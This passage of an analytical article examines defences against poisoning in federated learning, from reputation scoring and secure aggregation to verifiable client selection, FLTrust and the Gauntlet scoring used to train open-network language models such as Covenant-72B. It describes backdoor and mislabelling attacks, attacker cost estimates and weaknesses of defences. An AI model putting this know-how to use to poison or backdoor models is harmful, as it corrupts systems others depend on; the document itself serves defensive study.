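Chu and colleagues then made three of the ten clients malicious. In one test, these clients tried to make the classifier mistake health pages for harmless ones. The reputation method's final accuracy was at least 1.4 percentage points higher than that of every other method, and it converged 1.8 to 2 times as fast. In the other test, the malicious clients tried to plant a backdoor that worked only on pages with certain words, and the reputation method's accuracy lead was between 3.5 and 33.6 points. When 10% to 50% of clients were malicious, average attack success rates were at least 82.8% higher against the other methods than against the reputation method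 in the first test, and at least 72.3% higher in the second. These differences are presumably relative, so a rate of 18% would be 80% higher than a rate of 10%.

In the first version of the paper, from January 2022, Chu and colleagues reported that every defence, including their own, became ineffective against mislabelling as the share of malicious clients approached 50%. The October version describes their method as resistant up to that share. The rescaling of reputations seems to be new in the later version and may explain much of the improvement, because it can remove the least trusted clients altogether.

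When eight of the ten clients were malicious, the server reduced the weight of all eight to zero from the second round on. This is hard to explain, because an audit that compares clients with the majority should normally favour the eight, and the theorem doesn't cover this case.

The mislabelling attack may also have been a fairly easy test. FRM-Sec, the study's public code repository, lists results for an earlier defence that this one builds on. There, four attackers who mislabelled photographs lowered the accuracy of plain averaging from 88.96% to 82.11%. The median reached 82.01% and the trimmed mean 82.35%, so neither helped much. FoolsGold did no better than guessing even without attackers, again probably because of unsuitable settings.

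### Fifty people and 300 web pages

For the live trial, the researchers built a Chrome extension called EITR, short for "Elephant in the Room". Each of the 50 participants received 20 pages drawn from a set of 300 related to COVID-19. IMDEA Networks, the Madrid research institute that hosted the trial, asked participants to classify the pages as sensitive or not "from your perspective". It expected the task to take less than ten minutes and offered a chance to win a gift card.

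The trial lasted 100 rounds of training, but the study does not give its length in days. Participants apparently labelled their pages only once, so the later rounds gave the server more updates but no new evidence about anyone's conduct. According to the instructions, the extension also sent the labels themselves to the institute's server. So the training was probably a simulation with real labels, and the trial did not test whether people's browsers could train the model while keeping their labels private.

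To measure accuracy, four privacy experts labelled 100 pages from a web search for sensitive sites about COVID-19. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They classed 85 pages as sensitive health pages. The model settled after about 30 rounds and averaged 80.36% accuracy, compared with 53.13% for the old central classifier.

That comparison favours the new model, because the old one had not been trained on any pages about COVID-19. The trial did not include plain averaging on the same 50 people's labels, so it can't show how much of the gain came from reputation. The accuracy figure is also less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that labelled every page as health would score 85% if 85 of the 100 test pages are about health. A better measure is the chance that the model ranks a random sensitive page above a random harmless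 one. This was 79%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What the trial can show about detection

None of the participants had instructions to attack, and a raffle for a gift card gave them a reason to hurry but no reason to sabotage a classifier. In their slides for *Securing Federated Sensitive Topic Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Chu and colleagues point out that they did not limit the number of attackers in the trial and that the method still performed well. But nobody knows whether there were any attackers, so the trial provides no false negative rate.

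The test with real users is more informative about honest people. Most participants ended with intermediate reputations, a few with very low ones and some with very high ones. Chu and colleagues attribute the spread to different ideas of what counts as sensitive, which is plausible given that even the experts often disagreed. In one of their simulations, 80% of the clients that kept attacking ended below 0.5, about half the reputation of an honest client. A server that excluded everyone below 0.5 would probably also have excluded many of the real participants for answering from their own perspective, as instructed.

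Later systems use narrower measures of reputation. Jia and colleagues keep a separate reputation for each kind of task, so a client can have a score of 0.85 for images and 0.42 for language. *A Second Opinion for Every Label* (2026) estimates trust for each label by combining a model's prediction for the example with an estimate of how often the client confuses one class with another. If somebody tends to label ordinary news about the pandemic as health information, such a method could lower the trust estimate for those labels but not for the same person's religion labels. The method addresses mislabelling but not clients that send harmful updates, and it assumes that each example has a correct label, which is doubtful for the label "sensitive".

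Attackers who resemble honest clients remain a problem. Chu and colleagues argued in 2022 that attackers could not balance damage against loss of reputation, because only the server can compute the scores. However, the 2026 paper *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* counts subjective logic among the reputation methods that become unreliable against stealthy attackers.

Like other reputation systems, this one depends on stable identities, but the trial required only an email address. In the same slides, Chu and colleagues suggest certificates tied to people's real identities as future work. Their next defence, *FedQV* (Chu and Laoutaris, 2024), has clients vote on the combined update and works better when voting budgets depend on reputation. According to *Robust Federated Inference* (2025), FedQV also assumes stable identities.

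## Attestation, random selection and hidden updates on phones

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) described the system Google used to train models for the Gboard keyboard and other Android apps. A reputation system has to recognise returning clients, but Google designed its system so that phones take part anonymously. The server checked that phones were genuine and then chose among them at random, without judging their past conduct.

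### How the server chooses phones

A phone could take part in training only while it was idle, charging and on an unmetered connection such as wi-fi. It also needed a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory. If the owner unplugged it or started using it, training stopped. These rules protected the owner's battery and data allowance but didn't make the model more secure.

In 2019 a round ran as follows:

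1. Eligible phones contact the server and say which model they are ready to train.
2. The server selects a few hundred of them, out of as many as tens of thousands, and tells the others when to try again.
3. The selected phones train and send their updates.
4. If enough updates arrive in time, the server combines them. Otherwise it abandons the round.

The server chose phones by reservoir sampling, which does not require knowing how many will check in. To fill 300 places, the server accepts the first 300 phones. It then accepts the nth phone with probability 300/n, replacing a random phone already in the sample. At the end, every phone that checked in has had the same chance of being selected.

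Between 6% and 10% of selected phones dropped out, so the server typically invited 130% of the number it needed. To get 300 updates, it would invite 390 phones. If 10% dropped out, 351 would remain, and the server could ignore the slowest 51.

The pool of available phones varied by time of day and country. Four times as many American phones took part at the busiest time as at the quietest, and in some countries most people rarely have an unmetered connection. Google relied on live tests of the finished model to reveal any resulting bias.

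Apple's rules were similar. According to *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021), devices had to pass attestation and ran tasks only while plugged in, idle and on an unmetered network. Apple also required owners to opt in, which the paper describes as another possible source of bias.

### What attestation rules out

Attestation lets the server check that a client is a genuine phone running the genuine app. This should exclude altered versions of the app and emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone on another computer. It also makes sybils expensive, because each one needs a real device. Bonawitz and colleagues claim only "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices.

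Attestation cannot verify that the data on a phone were produced honestly. A genuine phone will train correctly on whatever its owner has typed, including text meant to influence the model. Bonawitz and colleagues mention a concern about content farms, in which people use ordinary phones to steer a model, but their paper does not address it.

Some systems extend attestation to the training itself. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites Intel's OpenFL, in which clients train inside protected hardware and the server checks which code they ran. This prevents a client from altering its update after training, but the client can still train on corrupted data.

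### How secure aggregation hides an update

Secure aggregation shows the server the sum of the updates and nothing else. Suppose that clients A, B and C have updates of 2, 3 and 10 for one parameter. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 70 for B and C, the clients send:

- A: 2 + 50 + 20 = 72
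- B: 3 − 50 + 70 = 23
- C: 10 − 20 − 70 = −80

The total is 15, the same as for the original updates, because the secret numbers cancel out. In the real protocol, the numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, so each masked value looks completely random.

If a client drops out after the clients have agreed on their masks, its masks no longer cancel. Clients therefore give each other shares of their keys beforehand, so that a large enough group of the remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks. In 2019 the server's computation grew with the square of the number of clients, so Google ran the protocol in groups of up to a few hundred and added up the group totals without further protection.

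In the example, the server cannot tell that C sent 10, so it cannot use Krum, the median, FoolsGold or FLDetector. It cannot use reputation either, because the phones are anonymous, and each phone's record would be short anyway. Daly and colleagues report that Google trained a Japanese keyboard model on the older system for 3,000 rounds, with 6,500 phones in each. That makes 19.5 million places for 8.5 million phones, or an average of 2.3 rounds per phone. Even a long record of consistent updates would not prove that a phone is honest, as Xie and colleagues showed with FLDetector.

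The server could run a coarser audit by taking the median of the group totals, much as in bucketing, but one malicious client can corrupt its whole group's total. With groups of 100, if 1% of all clients were malicious, about 63% of groups would contain at least one, which is too many for the median. If only 0.01% were malicious, about 1% of groups would be affected. The audit's usefulness therefore depends on how many phones an attacker is likely to control.

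### Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

A client can also use a *zero-knowledge proof* to show the server that its hidden update meets some condition without revealing anything else about the update. The usual condition is a norm bound, which limits the update's overall length or the change to any single parameter.

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) tested in *RoFL* how much such bounds help against backdoors. One malicious client among the 30 or 40 in a round could plant a backdoor in that round, unless there was a bound on length. When the malicious client took part in every round without a bound, the backdoor worked on more than 95% of the targeted handwritten digits and more than 80% of the targeted photographs. A suitable bound prevented this too, with hardly any loss of accuracy, but bounds were of limited use against backdoors on rare inputs.

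In RoFL, the client first sends a *commitment* to each parameter of its update, which hides the value from the server and prevents the client from changing it later. The server can add up commitments without opening them, so they are compatible with secure aggregation. The client then proves that every committed value lies within the permitted range. To prove that the update's overall length is within a limit, it also commits to the squares of the values and proves that their sum is small enough.

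When the server only needs to check that parameters are within a set range, it can save time by checking a random sample, which it picks after the client has committed to all of them. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a harmful update would exceed the limit in at least 0.5% of its parameters. About 3,700 checks would then reduce the chance of missing it to one in 100 million, however large the model is.

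The table shows the time per round in the 2021 experiments, which had 48 clients. The times for checking every parameter of the two largest models are extrapolations.

| Task | Parameters | Secure aggregation alone | With every parameter checked | With a random sample checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 2 s | 122 s | 20 s |
| Photographs, small model | 62,000 | 2 s | 251 s | 38 s |
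| Photographs, larger model | 273,000 | 21 s | 2,216 s | 131 s |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 881 s | 5,386 s | 1,114 s |

Sampling makes the proofs fast enough to be practical but hardly reduces the data that clients send, which was about 25 times as much as with secure aggregation alone. For 262,000 parameters, each client sent 51 MB, which Lycklama and colleagues compare to a few minutes of high-definition video. But the amount grows in proportion to the model's size. For the next-word model that Google described in 2019, which had 1.4 million parameters, each phone would have had to send about 270 MB per round, whereas the updates in Google's system were tens of megabytes at most.

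*EIFFeL* (2021) can enforce any check on clients' updates and sums only those that pass. With 100 clients and 10% poisoning, it trained a digit classifier as accurately as it would have without poisoning, taking 2.4 seconds per iteration. However, handwritten digits are an easy test, as Khan and colleagues warned.

ACORN reduces the work of masking. According to *Armadillo* (2025), each client shares masks with only a few neighbours, and the number of neighbours grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. In a round of 1,000 clients with 20 neighbours each, 10,000 pairs would share masks, compared with 499,500 if every client shared masks with every other. In ACORN-detect, one version of the protocol, the server can tell that a client has cheated but may then be unable to complete the sum, so a malicious client can still waste a round. *OLYMPIA* (2023), a framework for simulating such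 protocols, implements ACORN without its proofs, so its timings don't include the time spent checking updates.

*Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) proposes a stricter check. The server trains a reference model, w_S, on clean data of its own, and each client proves that its model w_i satisfies

‖w_i − w_S‖ ≤ τ_e and cos(w_i, w_S) ≥ τ_c

so it must be close to the reference in both distance and direction. This rules out more harmful updates than a norm bound does. But it requires representative clean data, and it may reject honest clients whose data are unusual. The proof keeps the update private without making the audit any more accurate.

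### Training in protected server hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. If the server combines updates inside one, the program can examine each update while the company that owns the machine sees only the result. This removes the conflict between auditing and secrecy if the hardware is secure. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has known weaknesses.

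Google has since moved the training itself into such hardware. In the system Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, a phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them with a policy listing the programs allowed to use them. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption keys only to those programs. The policies and programs appear in a public log, so outsiders can check what Google may do with the data. The released models have *differential privacy*, which means random noise hides the influence of any single phone.

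The new system reaches more phones because each one has to upload its data only once. For the Japanese model, the old system used 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point over 38 days. It favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular times. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all equally.

Google also tested an English model on groups of 3.5 million devices. It needed a third of the privacy budget (the permitted loss of privacy) of the model then in use, and people typed just as fast with it. Training took three weeks instead of two months. So far the models have had at most 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues mention that Apple also runs large language models for its users on protected servers, but they don't mention training models there.

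The change should make poisoning harder. Phones no longer compute updates, so a malicious client can upload bad data but can't send an arbitrary update. The server's program could also audit each phone's contribution without revealing it to Google. A reputation system would still have few contributions from each phone to judge, because the English model used each phone's data at most three times in 5,000 rounds. The published tests measure coverage, privacy and typing quality, but not resistance to malicious clients.

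### How many phones an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that attackers can control only a tiny share of phones. They assume that an attacker has to buy or break into real devices, and put the price of a phone at about $25. The attacker also bears the costs of taking control of the phones, avoiding detection and keeping up with changes to the app. An attacker with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords or committing fraud. They therefore consider it realistic for an attacker to control at most 0.01% of clients if those clients alter their updates, and at most 0.1% if they only corrupt their data.

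Mozaffari and colleagues described shares above 10%, but those assume fake clients, which need no phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that a provider with millions of fake accounts should improve its attestation before using federated learning. The low figures are therefore plausible where attestation works, but not for an app that anyone can join with an email address.

Even with attestation, the cost depends on how many phones train each model. Of Gboard's roughly one billion installations, only 35.5 million were available for the Japanese model. The table applies the $25 price to populations of different sizes and excludes all other costs.

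| Phones in the population | 0.01% malicious | 0.1% malicious | 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $2.5 million | $25 million | $2.5 billion |
| 35.5 million | $89,000 | $890,000 | $89 million |
| 1 million | $2,500 | $25,000 | $2.5 million |

Controlling 10% of the phones that train the Japanese model looks infeasible, but a well-funded attacker could afford 0.1%. For an app with a million users, the price of the phones would hardly be an obstacle.

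The claim that simple defences are enough has stronger support, at least for attacks on overall accuracy. In the 2021 experiments with 1% malicious clients, a norm bound protected accuracy about as well as the more complex robust rules. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than 5% with a norm bound and not at all with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. But Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million comparisons for a round of 5,000 clients, while a norm bound needs one calculation per client.

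The case for plain averaging without a bound is weaker. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute its good results to the many rounds in which the server selects no malicious clients. In their tests, they sampled 25 to 50 clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, at least one would take part in about 0.5% of rounds with 50 clients, and in 48% of rounds with the 6,500 phones per round that Google used for the Japanese model. Without a bound, one altered update can be enough to ruin the model, so a large service should not rely on sampling alone.

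The paper also gives conflicting figures for plain averaging on FEMNIST. Its introduction reports losses of two points from corrupted data and ten from altered updates, but its results section gives about five and two.

### When the server chooses dishonestly

Secure aggregation is meant to hide each client's update from the server, but the server still chooses who takes part. If 1% of 100,000 clients secretly work with the server, those 1,000 are more than enough to fill a round of a few hundred, and the server could use them to expose an honest client's update.

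In *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Thai and colleagues (2022) showed that biased selection can reveal private information even if no client helps the server. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, the server correctly judged whether a photograph was in a victim's training data 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Dishonest clients can also weaken differential privacy when clients supply the noise. In *Lotto*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024) calculated that if 40% of the selected clients added no noise, the privacy loss after 50 rounds would be 11.8 instead of the planned 6. A higher number means less privacy.

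Lotto prevents the server from picking clients freely. It relies on a *verifiable random function*, which turns a secret key and the round number into a number that looks random, together with a proof that this is the only number the key could have produced. To select 200 of 200,000 clients, Lotto works as follows:

1. Before training, a registration authority gives every client a secret key and publishes a matching public key.
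2. At the start of the round, each client computes its number and volunteers if the number falls in the lowest 0.13% of the range. On average 260 clients volunteer, 1.3 times as many as necessary, so the round is unlikely to fall short.
3. The server reduces the volunteers to 200 at random and sends the list to all of them, with the proofs.
4. Each client checks the proofs, the length of the list, and that the server has not understated the size of the population.
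5. The clients sign the list and check each other's signatures, which shows that they all received the same one. A client that finds a discrepancy withdraws.

The server might cheat in step 3 by removing only honest clients, but that raises the expected share of dishonest clients by a factor of at most about 1.3. If 1,000 of the 200,000 clients collude with the server, the chance that they fill more than ten of the 200 places is about one in eight million.

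In the 2024 tests with up to 700 clients, Lotto lengthened rounds by at most 10% and increased network traffic by less than 1%. Participants took up to 40% longer to do their part, but they worked in parallel, so this added little to the length of a round.

Lotto can also approximate Oort. The server first removes clients that are among the slowest 20% or have the least useful data, then applies the verifiable draw to the rest. On three tasks, training was as fast as with Oort or slightly faster. A client that exaggerates its loss should gain less than it does under Oort, because every remaining client has the same chance of being drawn.

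A dishonest server could still remove honest clients in the first step, so the clients enforce a minimum size for the remaining pool. If 5% of all clients are dishonest and the server may remove three quarters of the population, dishonest clients could make up 20% of those left.

Nguyen and colleagues use a similar draw but take its random input from a blockchain, a public record that no single party controls. If the server leaves out a client that won a place, the client can publish its proof on the blockchain and force the server to include it. With a million clients and 10,000 places per round, checking the proofs took the server 5.8 seconds in 2022, and each client needed about 0.03 seconds.

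Both methods require registered keys, which are difficult to combine with Google's anonymous check-in. But registration can make sybils harder to create, and Jiang and colleagues give the example of a Hong Kong certificate that requires a personal identity document. Verifiable selection only keeps the share of malicious clients in each round close to their share of the population, so it does not reduce poisoning by itself.

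### Selection around trusted hardware

Running the selection inside protected hardware does not fully solve the problem, because the machine's owner still controls the messages and stored data going in and out. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) showed that a dishonest owner could use this control to influence who contributes or to expose individual updates. In one CIFAR-10 test, the owner let only 20 clients contribute to each round, and accuracy was 72%, against 86.6% in normal training. In another test, the owner excluded clients that had pictures of a particular class, and the model recognised only 12.5% of that class.

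DIST-FL replaces the single server with several, each with its own protected hardware. A system of 2f + 1 servers can tolerate f malicious ones, so five servers can tolerate two. One server leads each round, but two protections limit its power.

The first is a shared record that servers can add to but not delete from. The leader has to record the selection and the combined update there before anyone can see them, so it can't run a step again and choose the result it prefers.

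The second, called *Proof-of-Input*, prevents the leader from quietly dropping updates. The leader publishes a list of the updates it has received, and the other servers send it any that are missing. The leader may combine the updates only after f + 1 servers have reported. With five servers that means three, at least one of which must be honest.

With these protections, accuracy was 86.6% in the first test and 84.0% for the targeted class in the second. Training was moderately slower, taking about 2,350 seconds to converge instead of 1,210 with one protected server. A version that recorded every client's update had reached only 33% accuracy after 2,480 seconds, and a purely cryptographic alternative had reached 39% after 2,097 seconds.

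The accuracy figures may not be reliable. Wu and colleagues say the security tests ran for 30 rounds, yet they also report 86.6% accuracy for 1,000 rounds without an attack. The guarantee requires most of the servers to be honest, so if one company runs all five, clients still have to trust that company.

Wu and colleagues list an earlier Google design as safe against repeated aggregation but not against biased selection. The September 2026 system also prevents a program from releasing two versions of the same result. If training fails in round 206 and the last published model is from round 200, training can resume only from a point after that model was complete. The protected program adds the privacy noise itself, so the noise doesn't depend on the honesty of other clients.

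An operator could still make the model less representative by withholding some uploads. Jiang and colleagues consider such sabotage unlikely because a company gains nothing by spoiling a model it has paid to train. This argument is weaker for a small group of users, because an operator could leave out their data with little effect on overall accuracy.

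## Gauntlet and language models trained by open networks

Some networks let anybody with suitable hardware help train a language model, and pay cryptocurrency for useful work. Without the contracts that bind hospitals or the attestation that keeps fake phones out of Google's system, these networks test whether a client's update improves the model. The result determines whether they use the update and how much the client earns.

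Such a test requires data that the tester can trust. Operators of phone services have little of it, because they use federated learning to train on data they cannot see. Open networks train on public text and use federated learning to pool computing power, so they have plenty of trusted data.

### Scoring updates against trusted data

The idea first appeared as a defence for ordinary federations. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a small, clean dataset, usually of 100 examples. They mention that Google had employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset for its next-word model. In every round the server trains on its examples just as a client would, which gives it an update of its own, g₀. It then does the following:

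1. It calculates the cosine similarity between g₀ and each client's update. This is the client's trust score, except that negative values become zero.
2. It rescales every update to the length of g₀.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

Suppose clients A, B and C have similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6. A supplies two thirds of the combined update, B supplies one third and C supplies nothing, however large its update is.

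In the main 2020 tests, 20% of clients were malicious. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data. The middle column gives the worst result across four attacks on overall accuracy, one of which Cao and colleagues designed to target FLTrust.

| Rule | Accuracy, no attack | Lowest accuracy under attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 84% | 10% | 100% |
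| Krum | 46% | 10% | 7% |
| Median | 75% | 18% | 96% |
| FLTrust | 82% | 80% | 2% |

FLTrust does not need an honest majority, because it compares clients with the server rather than with one another. When handwritten digits were spread evenly across clients, its model misclassified 4% of test images even with 60% of clients malicious. The clients' data still improved accuracy, since with unevenly spread data a model trained only on the server's 100 examples misclassified 21% of test images, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

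One of Cao and colleagues' own tests suggests that FLTrust ignores some honest updates, although they write that it considers all the clients' updates. With no attack, the error rate on digits rose from 5% to 28% when they kept negative trust scores instead of setting them to zero. That change can only matter if some honest updates had negative scores, so FLTrust must have ignored those updates. Cao and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. Shrestha and Joshi's later audit, which also relies on data held by the server, rejected many honest updates when clients' data were very uneven.

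FLTrust also has a theorem that bounds the error for any number of malicious clients. The theorem assumes that the trusted examples and all the clients' data come from the same distribution, and that the loss is strongly convex. The bound grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to trusted examples. For a neural network with a million parameters and a trusted set of 100 examples, it is too loose to be of much practical use.

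### Payment as a means of selection

The best-documented open training runs took place on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI-related work. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded it in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). Bittensor consists of *subnets*, each with its own task. On a training subnet, clients compute updates, *validators* score them, and the network combines the validators' scores. Validators must deposit cryptocurrency, which they can lose if they score dishonestly or carelessly.

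*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces *Gauntlet*, a scoring system for one of these subnets. In this version, anybody could join, but the validator with the largest deposit did much of the server's job by supplying the official copy of the model and the list of clients whose updates counted.

Payment takes over part of the role of client selection. The network invites nobody and relies on clients to stay if they earn more than their hardware costs and to leave if they don't. That should discourage free-riders, although payment also attracts them, since copying another client's update would be pointless if it earned nothing. A poisoner may have other goals and be willing to lose money, so validators still have to recognise harmful updates.

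### Measuring the value of an update

Oort relies on clients to report how useful they are. A Gauntlet validator measures it by trying out each update separately:

LossScore(p) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ_p, D)

Here θ is the current model, Δ_p is client p's update, and L(θ, D) is the model's loss on D, a random sample of the training text. β has a minus sign because updates in this system point in the direction that raises the loss, so the model has to move the other way. If the trial lowers the loss from 3.000 to 2.998, the client scores 0.002, and if it raises the loss, the score is negative.

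The factor β sets the size of the trial step. Lidin and colleagues made it smaller than the learning rate used in training, because one client's update is noisier than the average of many. Larger steps were more likely to raise the loss and made the ranking of clients less consistent.

Each trial requires running the model on the sample again, so the validators could test only five clients per round in the 2025 run. A client's score may also vary widely between successive rounds even if the client changes nothing. Rankings within a round are more stable, and clients that process more text tend to rank higher.

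Gauntlet therefore discards the size of the scores and keeps only the ranking of the clients tested. It enters the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, to give each client a *loss rating*. Like chess ratings, loss ratings make it possible to compare clients that were never tested in the same round.

### Checks against copied work

Clients in this network can download one another's updates, so a client could submit a copy of another client's update. It could also register several identities and submit the same update under each. FoolsGold would look for updates that are too similar. Gauntlet instead assigns each client its own portion of text in every round and checks whether the client has trained on it.

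To do this, the validator calculates the loss score twice, once on the client's assigned text and once on random text. Training usually helps most on the text a model has just seen, so an honest client's update should do better on the assigned text. The validator records the results in a running average:

μ(new) = γ · μ(old) + (1 − γ) · s

The value of s is 1 if the update does better on the assigned text and −1 if it does worse. The factor γ determines how slowly old results fade, and μ starts at zero for every client.

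If an honest client passes 80% of these comparisons, its μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copier has never trained on its assigned text, so it should pass about half the time and have a μ near zero. With γ at 0.9, chance would typically move a copier's μ about 0.23 away from zero, and at times it would resemble that of a mediocre honest client. Lidin and colleagues do not report how often honest clients or copiers pass.

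The check lets honest clients train on additional text or improve the training method. Lidin and colleagues consider this an advantage over systems that verify an exact calculation, which would reject a client that found a better way to train.

### Quick checks on many clients

In every round, validators also run checks that need less computation on a larger group of clients, which always includes those whose updates currently count. A client fails if its update is missing, has the wrong format, or arrives outside a short time window.

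A client also fails if its copy of the model appears to be more than three rounds out of date. To check this, the client sends the validator two values from each block of parameters. The server's combined update moves every parameter up or down by the same amount, the learning rate. Dividing the average difference between the client's values and the validator's by the learning rate therefore gives a rough estimate of how many rounds the client is behind.

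A client that fails any quick check has its μ multiplied by 0.75. This happens at every failed check, so the penalties compound.

### From scores to pay and influence

A client's overall score is the product of μ and its loss rating. Its share of the payment is

(score − lowest score)² / Σ (score − lowest score)²

where the sum runs over all clients. Squaring makes it less attractive to split hardware between identities. Lidin and colleagues give the example of somebody with ten graphics processors, who they would prefer to run one strong client instead of ten weak ones. Suppose the lowest score is zero and a client's score is proportional to its computing power. One client with ten processors then has a squared score of 10² = 100, while ten clients with one processor each have a total of 10 × 1² = 10. If other clients' scores stay the same, splitting up costs the owner most of the payment.

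But this depends on how quickly scores rise with computing power. If ten times the power only raised the score by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, one large client would earn the same as ten small ones combined. Lidin and colleagues showed that a client with twice the data gets a higher rating, but not that the difference is large enough to make splitting unprofitable.

The updates of the 15 highest-scoring clients each get a weight of 1/15, and all other updates get none. Lower-ranked clients can still earn money, which keeps replacements available if one of the top 15 drops out. Because the weights are equal, somebody with several clients in the top 15 has several times the influence of somebody with one.

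The table shows a client whose μ starts at 0.60 and whose loss rating stays at 30, assuming that γ is 0.9 and that the validator recalculates the score after every round.

| Round | Event | μ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Validator tests the update, which does better on the assigned text | 0.64 | 19.2 |
| 2 | Client passes the quick checks | 0.64 | 19.2 |
| 3 | Update arrives late | 0.48 | 14.4 |
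| 4 | Update arrives late | 0.36 | 10.8 |
| 5 | Update arrives late | 0.27 | 8.1 |
| 6 | Update arrives late | 0.20 | 6.1 |
| 7 | Validator tests the update, which does better on the assigned text | 0.28 | 8.5 |

The four failed checks reduce the client's score by 68%. Because the payment formula squares the score, the client's pay falls by about 90% if the lowest score is zero and other clients' scores don't change. The client would probably also drop out of the top 15.

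This is a harsh penalty for what may have been a poor internet connection. After round 6, the client has to pass eight comparisons in a row to get back to a μ of 0.64. If validators test five of 25 clients per round, that takes about 40 rounds on average.

A client with a bad record has a clearer way to improve it than in FLARE, because any client can keep submitting updates and validators choose at random whom to test. However, the client has to keep training while it earns very little.

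### The run with 1.2 billion parameters

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. They provided a training program that processed about 400,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per client per round, but clients could change the program and had time to process more tokens in each round.

The researchers compared the result with a model they had trained conventionally, using the equivalent of 15 clients and the standard 400,000 tokens each. The two models did about equally well on three multiple-choice tests:

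| Test | Open network | Conventional training |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right ending for a passage (HellaSwag) | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 59.2% | 58.9% |

In the first half of the run, the open network's model improved faster than the conventional one. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that payment encouraged clients to process more text or tune their training. They could not measure how much text the clients used, but they estimate 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model. If the clients used 200 billion, the network would have needed two thirds more text to reach the same result.

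They also simulated three clients to test the loss rating. One followed the standard program, another processed twice as much text, and the third paused for three rounds and then continued with an outdated model. The client with more text soon had a clearly higher rating than the standard one, and the client that had paused fell behind. The results are useful, but none of the three clients was trying to cheat or do harm.

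### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) reported a model 60 times as large, with 72 billion parameters, which an open network had trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each client needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. In each round, clients trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed to less than a hundredth of their original size.

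Gauntlet worked much as before, except that up to 20 clients could contribute to a round. The system also rescaled updates relative to their median length, so that one unusually long update could not dominate the average. FLTrust instead rescales updates to the length of the server's own update. The median can replace that length if most clients are honest and their updates have similar lengths, which is plausible when everyone trains on samples of the same text.

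On average, 24.4 clients submitted an update in each round and Gauntlet used 16.9 of these updates, so each accepted client supplied about 6% of the combined update. At least 70 different identities contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues consider this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can pass to a new owner without changing their count. But one owner can hold several identities, so the number of independent participants could be lower than 70.

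The table compares the model with two models of similar size that companies or research groups trained in conventional data centres. None of the models were given examples to imitate when answering.

| Test | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65 billion) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
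| Easier science questions (ARC-Easy) | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Physical reasoning (PIQA) | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| Elementary science facts (OpenBookQA) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| Passage endings (HellaSwag) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

Covenant-72B did best on two of the seven tests, and LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text, did best on the other five. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of open participation, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. For example, a final training phase on 14 billion tokens of better text raised Covenant-72B's general knowledge score from 62.5% to 67.1%.

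Two other training runs over the internet, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, accepted only approved participants and produced smaller, weaker models than Covenant-72B. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, scored 32.7% on general knowledge, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion, scored 24.2%. Covenant-72B is therefore a considerable advance for this kind of training, though not for language models in general. Clark (2026) points out in *ImportAI 449* that LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips at a time, while developers of the most advanced models use tens or hundreds of thousands.

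### What a loss score can miss

Both runs used paid clients that nobody had vetted, and both produced working models. The published results don't show whether Gauntlet kept harmful updates out or there were too few to matter. Neither paper reports how many clients were malicious or how many of them the validators caught, so the false positive and false negative rates are unknown.

The participation figures for Covenant-72B do not fill this gap. Gauntlet left out almost a third of the updates, or the work of about 60 processors in a typical round. Some of those updates came from clients that failed a check or seemed to be copying, some were of low quality, and others may have been good but exceeded the limit of 20.

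Lidin and colleagues were open about the remaining risks in 2025. They listed two:

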